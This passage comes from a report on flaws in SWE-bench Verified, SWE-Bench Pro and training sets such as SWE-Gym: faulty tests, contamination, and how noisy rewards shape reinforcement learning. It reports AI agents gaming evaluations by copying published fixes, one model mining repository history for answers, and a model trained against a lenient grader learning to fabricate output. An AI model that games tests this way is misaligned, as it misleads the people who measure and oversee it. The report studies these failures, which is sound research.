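- 7 have other faults.

If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score on Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave about 14 sound tasks unsolved.

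The 59.4% share applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. Some of the other 362 tasks may have tests that are too lenient, which helps models pass. The 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of Verified, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

Later models exceeded the supposed maximum of 84%. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so it passed at least 57 of the 82. A model may pass such a task by remembering a required name, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`, by finding the name during the test, or by guessing it from the project's conventions. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

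### The audit of Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

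Models had nevertheless reached 80.3% on Pro, or 587 tasks. If 30% are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. The exact minimum depends on which count of broken tasks is right.

| | Agent review | OpenAI's overall estimate | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | about 219 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | about 512 | 482 |
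| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | about 75 | 105 |

Several things could explain these passes:

- **Lenient tests:** The agent review gave this as the fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Even if the model passed all of them, at least 26 passes by the first count and 36 by the second need another explanation.
- **Answer lookup:** Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up after they blocked GitHub.
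- **Memory:** OpenAI found some contamination in Pro, though less than in Verified.
- **Good guesses:** A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, such as an obvious function name.
- **Errors in the audit:** The two reviews disagree about at least 49 tasks, so at least one of them misjudged some.

How much each of these contributed is unknown.

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and the company Reflection AI, later revised the benchmark. Engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. The team repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and dropped 89, about two-thirds in total. In 223 tasks, the only specific change was to files that run the tests or read their results, so the revision doesn't show that two-thirds of the tests were unfair.

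In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state. One of these tasks, from the security scanner Vuls, was to list the applications on a Mac. Agents reported an application as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system passed in the earlier runs. After the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems passed, which is strong evidence that the task was at fault, not the models.

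Datacurve, which promotes its own benchmark as an alternative, reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for Pro's tests. All three audits found overly strict tests to be a bigger problem than lenient ones. But OpenAI, like Dan and colleagues, looked for faults in the tests partly by examining models' failed attempts, which mainly reveal tests that are too strict.

### Wrong changes that pass Verified

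Researchers who examined successful attempts found many false positives. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined changes by three agent systems on Verified and found that 7.8% of all the changes were counted as correct even though they failed the project's full set of tests. The harness runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so it can miss damage that other tests would catch.

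The same study found that 29.6% of passing changes behaved differently from the human fix. Nearly half of these differences came from similar solutions that diverged in some detail. A difference is not necessarily an error, because more than one solution can be acceptable if the issue is vague.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of Verified's tasks. It first added tests for parts of the code that the existing ones didn't reach. It then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing changes from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

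That drop is larger than the estimated effect of contamination. But some of it may be spurious, because automatically written tests, like developers' tests, can be too strict. The human screening for Verified had done little about lenient tests, because the screeners mainly checked whether a correct solution would pass.

### What maintainers would merge

A change can also be correct but not good enough to use. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed agents' work on Verified as if it were an ordinary pull request. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks, by five models ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a change.

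Maintainers disagree about what good code looks like, so some rejections are weak evidence about the model. To measure this disagreement, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

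Some rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they shouldn't have passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench isn't meant to measure. Minor objections don't explain the whole gap, because even when METR also counted changes that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

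METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete on half of its attempts. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Verified has too few long tasks for either figure to be precise, but the difference shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition of success.

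METR did not conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems with code quality. The study covered 3 of Verified's 12 projects and one agent program, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the human changes. Newer models might do better, and METR considered its evidence of a growing gap weak.

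The study assumed that maintainers would also reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, METR showed them 31 failed changes for 27 issues, and they found good changes for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI examined the tasks that were hardest for o3, and METR's sample was small and not random. Many solutions to a task can also be wrong even if its test is unfair.

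### What wrong rewards do in training

The effect of test errors on training depends on whether they are random. Suppose that tests accept a correct change with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, whatever the change looks like. If the model solves the task with probability p, its average reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + p(a − b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this is 0.3 + 0.6p. The model can raise its reward only by solving the task more often, so training still favors correct solutions, but more weakly than with perfect tests. If b were larger than a, training would favor incorrect ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this argument for RL with noisy rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) defends imperfect tests using experiments on coding problems in which some test results were deliberately flipped.

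The faults in SWE-bench's tests are consistent rather than random, so a model can learn their patterns. The Pylint test rejects every solution without `get_annotation`, and the Flipt tests always accept a cache that does nothing.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced errors of this kind into the rewards for arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly:

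- When they rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format. Training took longer but reached a similar level in the end.
- When they accepted answers that were merely close, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50. With nothing left to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, the model stopped improving.
- When they accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model started to write programs with invented output, and its true accuracy fell to almost zero.

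The damage depended on what the model had to do to trigger the error, so the error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the grader accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", for example, progress only leveled off, because the model could add the word and still calculate properly.

That coding agents would respond in the same way is an inference. No single word will pass the tests of thousands of repositories, and the wrong solutions that pass may be honest attempts, as in the ordinary unit-test problems that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines. But the arithmetic results suggest that false positives could do more harm than false negatives, since a model can increase its reward by producing more wrong solutions that pass.

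### The errors in SWE-Gym

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every check in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either flagged a check as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the detail being checked. The researchers counted a fault only if the tests rejected such a fix and the models judged the fix reasonable.

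They found faults of this kind in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect details without seeing the models' verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code settled the detail, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 55%.

False positives were also common. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different changes that passed the tests and found that at least 26% were wrong. They counted a change as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before the human fix and still worked after it.

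In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks too hard for a model may therefore have faulty tests instead. *The Verification Horizon* likewise reports that unsolved tasks in another collection were more often of low quality.

Unfair tasks that the model never solves do little direct harm under GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Of the 512 tasks, 57 were of this type. They accounted for 11% of all groups of attempts but less than 1% of the groups that provided a training signal.

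The unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved had far more influence. They made up 17% of the sample but accounted for nearly 20% of the groups that had a training signal. Screening by difficulty keeps these tasks because some attempts pass and others fail.

One faulty test comes from pandas. The issue asks for a warning that the library will stop accepting JSON data in a certain form, but it doesn't specify the wording, and the hidden test requires the official wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two used the official wording and passed, while four others failed only because their wording was different. Training therefore made four reasonable fixes less likely and encouraged the model to reproduce the official wording.

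The model may have remembered that sentence from public code, though the researchers did not examine where the wording came from. If it did, a strict test can reward memorization during training as well as during evaluation.

### What cleaner rewards change

Zhang and colleagues repaired some of the unfair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and removed the rest. They then trained the same Qwen model on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had similar difficulty. The table shows scores on 397 tasks from Verified and on the revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over three training runs.

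| Training tasks | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks, with extra tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks instead of the original ones raised scores by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro. Scores varied by about as much between individual runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both benchmarks improved. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved did not produce the same gain, which fits the finding that these tasks barely affect training.

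The extra tests to catch wrong fixes made no detectable difference. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught only about a quarter of the false positives. The benchmarks also accept some wrong fixes, so they could miss an improvement.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE that had passed the usual checks. An agent wrote plausible but wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix earned the full reward.

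The researchers strengthened most of these tests and trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model reached 59.1% on Verified after 200 training steps with the new tests, but never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. All of these tasks originally had lenient tests, which may explain why the effect was clearer than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, so chance could account for part of the difference.

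The stronger tests also made training look less successful. By step 250, the model had fully mastered 29.0% of the tasks with the new tests and 40.9% with the old ones, where it could earn the reward without fixing the bug. Developers who compared the two sets by training reward alone would have kept the weaker tests.

Alibaba's Qwen team took a simpler approach in *The Verification Horizon*. They used a model to check whether each task's instructions were clear and matched its tests, and removed the tasks that failed. After RL on the remaining tasks, an internal Qwen model scored higher on Multilingual and Pro than one trained without the filter, and about the same on Verified.

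None of these repairs addresses the code quality that METR's maintainers complained about. Tests give a clear solution and a messy one the same reward if both pass, so RL on test results alone does not directly favor the clear one. This is an inference from the reward rule, not a measured cause of METR's results. One possible remedy is to have a model score the work as well. *SWE-RM* (2025) proposes a reward model that gives coding agents a continuous score without running the code.

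The Qwen team measured the effect of adding quality criteria on a different kind of work, building web pages. Judges scored each page for qualities such as function, layout and ease of use. When the judges saw only code and screenshots, the agent learned to write longer and longer code to raise its scores. A judge that also received recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, avoided this problem and led to higher scores on test tasks. The team also used this judge to select examples for the model to imitate, and an intermediate model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Quality criteria can improve a reward, but a model can learn to exploit them just as it exploits a lenient test.

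## What newer and private tests show about the gains

Scores on Verified and Pro rose steeply between 2024 and 2026, partly because of leaked answers, copied fixes and faulty tests. Newer benchmarks offer a check on these gains, because their tasks appeared after a model's training or have never been public. Scores on some of them have risen too, which is good evidence that models have become better at software engineering. But most of the newer tests are harder or graded more strictly, so they can't show how many points on the older benchmarks came from leaks, copying and faulty tests.

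### The rise on Verified and Pro

When OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of its tasks. Later scores are hard to compare because developers used their own agent software and sometimes left tasks out. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI. The testing company Vals AI (2026) reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it ran most models in one simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line. The table shows Vals AI's results next to published scores on Pro's public tasks.

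| Model | Available | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | about 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.2% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 97.0% | |

OpenAI says scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at the starting figure of about 23%. The 80.3% is Claude Fable 5's score, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

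The Pro scores do not all come from the same agent software, or harness. Fable 5 scored 80.3% in Anthropic's own harness. In June 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a standard harness, at 59.1%, according to Wombatech's page on SWE-bench Pro. Because the models also differ, the gap between the scores doesn't show how much Anthropic's harness added.

The late gains on Verified included hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 40% of the 42 tasks that should take a developer one to four hours, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 90%. However, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged seriously faulty, so the last few points of its score are weak evidence of skill.

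### Fresh tasks every month

Nebius also uses the pipeline behind its SWE-rebench training tasks to run a test. It keeps collecting newly fixed issues from GitHub and tries models on them, because a model can't have memorized a fix written after its training ended. Badertdinov and colleagues explain that Nebius runs each model five times in one fixed harness and flags a result if any of the tasks are older than the model.

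Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 65.3% of 57 tasks from February 2026, according to the SWE-rebench leaderboard. This is 13 points below its score on Verified, but the difference should not be called inflation, because the model's SWE-rebench score also changed by almost 14 points between two sets of new tasks. It had resolved only 51.7% of 48 tasks from January, AI-Radar reported. Between the two rounds, Nebius removed a limit of 80 steps, stopped giving models a demonstration, and began supplying the names of functions that some tests call.

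To show that scores are inflated, researchers need to compare tasks of equal difficulty that differ only in whether the model could have seen the answers. The experiment with disguised repositories came close, because it kept the tasks the same and changed how recognizable they were. Pro also allows such a comparison, since Scale AI holds back 858 of its tasks. If a model did much better on public tasks than on equally hard held-back ones, exposure to the answers would be a likely cause.

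Another approach is to compare two models on an old test and a new one. Both models face the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty largely cancels out:

extra gain of A on the old test = (A_old − B_old) − (A_new − B_new).

Badertdinov and colleagues published scores for two releases of the model DeepSeek-V3. On Verified, the December 2024 release scored 35.2% and the March 2025 release scored 39.7%, a gain of 4.5 points. On fresh tasks from March and April 2025, the score fell by 0.6 points, from 21.9% for the earlier release to 21.3% for the later one. The change on Verified was therefore 5.1 points better than the change on fresh tasks, and the researchers suggested contamination as a possible cause.

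The evidence is thin, though. Points are harder to gain on a harder test, so it is fairer to expect the newer release to improve by the same proportion on both tests. It would then have scored about 24.7% on the fresh tasks, 3.4 points above its actual score. The uncertainty from run to run was about half that gap. The newer release may also have improved at the kind of task in Verified without having seen the answers.

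The same calculation gives unstable results for newer models. In Vals AI's tests, MiniMax M2.5 beat GLM-5 by 2.8 points on Verified. On SWE-rebench, it trailed by 2.5 points in January and 8.2 in February. The January results suggest an extra gain of 5.3 points on Verified, and the February results suggest 11. SWE-rebench has about 50 tasks a month, so a few unusual ones can change the estimate by that much.

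### Tasks written from scratch

New tasks taken from GitHub become old within months, and their fixes are public from the start. Datacurve avoided this by having engineers write 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the solutions were never added to the projects. The agents have no internet access, and the hand-written tests check what a program does rather than how its code is organised.

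In the talk *DeepSWE: A Contamination-Resistant Coding Benchmark* (2026), James Shi of Datacurve said that many of the engineers who wrote the benchmark's tasks maintain the projects they wrote them for. The agent has to work out more for itself than in SWE-bench Pro, because the instructions are about half as long, averaging 2,158 characters, while the reference solutions average 668 lines.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE at its launch with 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor. GPT-5.5 had scored only 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, so a new test with unpublished answers can produce a higher score than an old public one. The order of the companies also changed, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had beaten GPT-5.5 on Pro with 64.3%.

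Answer lookup may explain part of that reversal. Shi reported that Opus 4.7 tried to recover the fix from a repository's history in 18% of the runs Datacurve examined, and that no GPT model did. Shi also described a weakness unrelated to leaks. Claude models left out part of a request in about two-thirds of the runs examined. For example, when asked to support both a synchronous and an asynchronous version of a feature, Claude might build only the synchronous one. Pro's instructions include a list of requirements, which may hide this weakness.

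Datacurve's test also covers only some of a programmer's work. Shi acknowledged that it has too few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising existing code.

### Criteria written by maintainers

METR found that maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests, a problem that Cognition's FrontierCode addresses. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the criteria for an acceptable change. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before the maintainers would merge it, and others concern qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

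The harness checks some criteria by running code. For example, it checks that the agent's own tests fail on the original program, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem. A language model judges criteria that code can't check, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions.

One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in a C++ program should use. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, so the change would have passed ordinary tests of the program's output. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored 0.

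FrontierCode provides some of the best evidence that recent gains are real. On its 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, in the same month that Fable 5 raised the record on Pro. Cognition had just released the benchmark and kept the tasks private. But some tasks are based on public pull requests, so a few solutions may have been available. Version 1.1 gives a score of 0 to runs that consult a published solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

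In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one place, the agent should also fix the same bug in related places.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
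| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Kimi K3's score fell by more than half between the two versions of the test, although both come from the same company and use the same kind of criteria. Harder tasks and stricter marking probably explain the drop. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28, so models that look similar on one test can differ greatly on a more demanding one.

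### Private company code

An agent can't have memorized code that a company never published. Pro includes 276 tasks from the private code of start-ups. According to Wombatech, the best score on these tasks in June 2026 was 47.1%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported 53.4% for that model on the public tasks. The gap is small, and the two figures were measured with different harnesses on different projects.

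Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a newer test built on code licensed from companies. In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to its invoices. Some businesses that use it set their own tax rate, some rely on an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to find out how the existing system represents these rules, then make the system work with the tax service and file each sale after payment.

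Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Real-SWE with 38.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 31.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 16.2%, although Sol had scored higher on Verified, with 96.2% to Gemini's 80.0%. This reversal is limited evidence against Verified because Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each model attempted every task eight times, but the 15-point gap between Sol and Gemini is still equivalent to only one and a half tasks.

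Private tests are also hard for outsiders to check. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing the benchmark's contents. Auditors found the faults in Verified and Pro because the tasks in both were public.

### The latest results together

The next table gives the most recent scores for each test. The DeepSWE figures come from Cognition's published comparison of seven models. Blank cells mean no comparable score is available here.

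| Test | Results from | Highest score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | September 2026 | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) | | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | June 2026 | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) | | | |
| SWE-rebench | Tasks from February 2026 | 65.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | | | |
| DeepSWE 1.1, by Datacurve | September 2026 | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
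| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 42.8% | | 17.7% |
| Real-SWE | September 2026 | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 33.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

Several of the publishers have a commercial interest in the results. Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own models. Datacurve builds training data, and Shi described DeepSWE as part of an effort to show that such data improves models. Scale AI also sells data, and Nebius releases training tasks from the pipeline that supplies its test. These interests don't make the scores wrong, and Cognition published a result in which its own SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among eight models.

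Kimi K3 is within four points of the top score on Verified but gets less than half the top score on FrontierCode 2.0 and Real-SWE. Leaked answers could produce this pattern, but so could a test that has become too easy. When every strong model solves nearly all the tasks, their scores are close together even if their abilities differ.

### What training carries over

If training on tasks in the SWE-bench format only taught models to pass that kind of test, the gains should disappear on other kinds of work. Cognition's results for SWE-2 help check this because they include scores for Kimi K3, the model it started from. Additional RL on coding tasks raised the score by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, which came out almost seven weeks after SWE-2. Scores were much lower on version 2.0, but the training helped about as much there as on the older version. However, Cognition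 designed both tests, and its training follows similar principles.

SWE-2 also improved on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, from 21.5% to 27.3%. One of its tasks is to replace part of a Python library for analysing networks with code that gives the same results and runs at least 5,000 times faster. This is very different from fixing a reported bug, so some of what the model learned seems to be general. Ye and colleagues also found that training a model to add missing features improved its command-line work and its ability to build whole programs.

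But SWE-2 solved only about half as many Terminal-Bench 4 tasks as Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8%. The two models were close on changes to existing projects, where SWE-2 was one point behind on FrontierCode 1.1 and almost six points ahead on Datacurve's DeepSWE. So success at repository work is a poor predictor of success at the hardest command-line tasks. The comparison can't show whether SWE-2's training was too narrow, because the models had different starting points.

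Judging code carried over less well than writing it, since the verifiers trained on SWE-Gym could not predict which changes maintainers would merge.

### ProgramBench becomes training material

A benchmark that replaces SWE-bench can also come to be used for training. Meta released ProgramBench in May 2026, with 200 tasks based on open-source programs that range from small utilities to the database SQLite. The agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. It then has six hours, without internet access, to write new source code that behaves the same way. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test.

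By August, the company Vetto had made its own 50-task version of ProgramBench. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents this version as a fairer benchmark but also describes such tasks as valuable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result. SWE-bench had been public for 14 months before SWE-Gym turned its format into training environments. Vetto was recommending ProgramBench's format for training after about three months, though this doesn't show that anyone had trained a model on it.

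ProgramBench suits RL better than SWE-bench in that the share of tests passed can serve as a partial reward, so an agent can learn from an attempt that reproduces half of a program's behaviour. On SWE-bench, an agent that changes nothing already passes most of the tests, whereas ProgramBench keeps a test only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it. Vetto warns that such a reward needs care, because an agent may earn many points by copying a program's outward features without its substance.

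Vetto has also automated much of the work of making new tasks. An agent builds the original program from its source code, and five models then write tests in up to 15 separate attempts. Other agents look for leaks, duplicate tests and ways to cheat, and repair what they can. People choose the projects and make the final decisions. This process can produce new training tasks in the test's format without using any of the original 200.

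## Whether tests of whole tasks resist becoming training targets

People who fund or build tests for AI systems can measure a component skill, such as writing a short function from a description, or a whole task that an employer would pay for, such as finding and fixing a reported bug. Testing whole tasks reveals more about the practical effects of AI. SWE-bench tests a whole task, though a fairly small one, and researchers turned its format into training material within 14 months, even though whole tasks may seem harder to train on because they take longer, cost more to set up and often have no single right answer.

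### The funding call of November 2023

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for tests of agents built on language models. It wanted to know whether such agents would soon be able to replace professionals, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research. Most existing tests consisted of self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy thought tests of that kind could not answer this, and it excluded new ones from the call.

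Open Philanthropy gave priority to tests with three properties. The tasks should closely resemble real work. The hardest ones should be consequential, meaning they would take a human expert at least a few hours. Scores should rise gradually as models improve, for example because the test gives partial credit or includes easier tasks modelled on steps of the hard ones. To get these properties, Open Philanthropy would accept a test that was expensive to run, needed human graders, gave varying results or had only ten or twenty tasks.

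These concessions would make a test hard to use for RL, which needs many attempts and quick grading of each. But Open Philanthropy made them for realism and did not describe them as a defence against training. Its preference for gradual scores would make a test easier to use for RL, because partial credit and easier tasks give a weak model something to learn from.

The call mentioned the risk that such tests would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy considered the risk real but smaller than the benefits. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, expected the tests to bring superhuman AI closer, since they might attract investment or help researchers improve their designs and training methods. Cotra also hoped the tests would convince people that AI was advancing quickly, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

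Before the launch, Cotra asked 47 experienced people working on extreme risks from AI whether the project would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and Cotra published the results on 10 November 2023. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. This is weak evidence of wider agreement, because Cotra chose the people and signed the request, the survey was not anonymous, and, as one critic pointed out, Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the respondents' field.

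Among the respondents, Nate Soares feared that such tests would give a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding to a warning. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said the answer depended on how much agent development the money would support. Habryka would have opposed a $5 million run that trained a leading model in many game environments, but was less worried about fine-tuning that cost less than $1 million.

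Open Philanthropy in the call and Cotra in the survey post considered how a test might help developers improve their methods, but did not discuss training models on the tasks themselves. Neither claimed that tests of whole tasks cannot become training material.

### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 from this call for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton, led by Karthik Narasimhan, one of SWE-bench's creators. The award dates from May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. The grant did not pay for the original SWE-bench, which came out a month before the call. Jimenez and colleagues credit the US National Science Foundation and Oracle for support.

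*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from October 2024, is a more likely product of the grant. It contains about 620 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, with an image or video in the issue or the tests. Narasimhan is a co-author, and he and his colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding but do not name the grant.

Their results also show that developers had fitted their agent software to SWE-bench before SWE-Gym came out. Two of four leading open systems relied so heavily on Python tools that the researchers gave up adapting them, and one of these used prior knowledge of SWE-bench's repositories. A third solved none of the development tasks until the researchers spent 15 hours writing a new JavaScript parser for it. The fourth, SWE-agent, came from the SWE-bench team and was the easiest to adapt, but it resolved only about 12% of the tasks.

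SWE-smith also thanks Open Philanthropy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but does not say which grant it received. Narasimhan is not one of its authors. Nothing published shows that the Princeton grant paid for SWE-smith's training tasks.

The evidence is much stronger for a grant to Berkeley from the same call. Open Philanthropy recommended $739,866 for Koushik Sen's team to develop a software engineering benchmark with its Repository2Environment (R2E) framework. Sen is an author of *R2E-Gym*, which acknowledges support from "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant". Money from a call for better measurement therefore almost certainly helped pay for a collection of training tasks, which Agentica and Together AI later used to train DeepSWE-Preview. R2E-Gym had other funders, and the paper does not state how much this grant contributed.

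In July 2024, before R2E-Gym existed, a critic objected online that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who develop agents: Narasimhan and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University. Open Philanthropy had recommended $547,452 for Neubig's research to develop a test of web-based office work. Neubig had co-founded the company behind OpenDevin, the agent program now called OpenHands. In the discussion that followed, one person suspected that the grant was directly funding OpenDevin and asked for more transparency.

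One respondent defended the general approach, arguing that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of someone's work even if other parts are harmful, and that with a benchmark it is unusually easy to check that the person did the job. They accepted that a benchmark gives researchers a target, but expected that researchers would otherwise have aimed at another benchmark of similar quality. Another respondent thought the grants could be worthwhile if they drew respected academics into work on AI safety.

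The critic's evidence was about the professors' other work, so it did not show that the grants had paid for better agents. R2E-Gym later strengthened the objection, although the grant money helped produce training tasks rather than agent software.

### Four conditions for training

The SWE-bench case suggests four conditions that make it practical to train on a type of task:

1. A program can mark the answer.
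2. The environment can be returned to its starting state cheaply, so that a model can try again.
3. There are many similar tasks.
4. Some attempts succeed.

SWE-bench's own training examples from 2023 met only the third condition with certainty. SWE-Gym added installed projects and working tests.

Automatic marking matters most for RL, which needs far more attempts marked than imitation does. DeepSWE-Preview made about 102,400 attempts during training. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed about 17,000 hours to mark them, or more than eight years of full-time work. At the same speed, a person could have marked all the trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected from GPT-4o and Claude for imitation in about 1,000 hours. A company could afford that, but human marking is a serious obstacle to large-scale RL.

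Resetting a task is easy only after someone has installed its software. For SWE-bench Multimodal, installation took an average of ten hours of manual work per repository, and even then the tests ran for only 679 of the 1,478 candidate tasks. Installation stopped being much of a barrier for ordinary software once language models could do it.

A large supply of tasks can partly make up for a low success rate. GRPO needs groups of attempts with mixed results. If there are N tasks, and the model solves each with probability p, the expected number of useful groups in one pass through the tasks is

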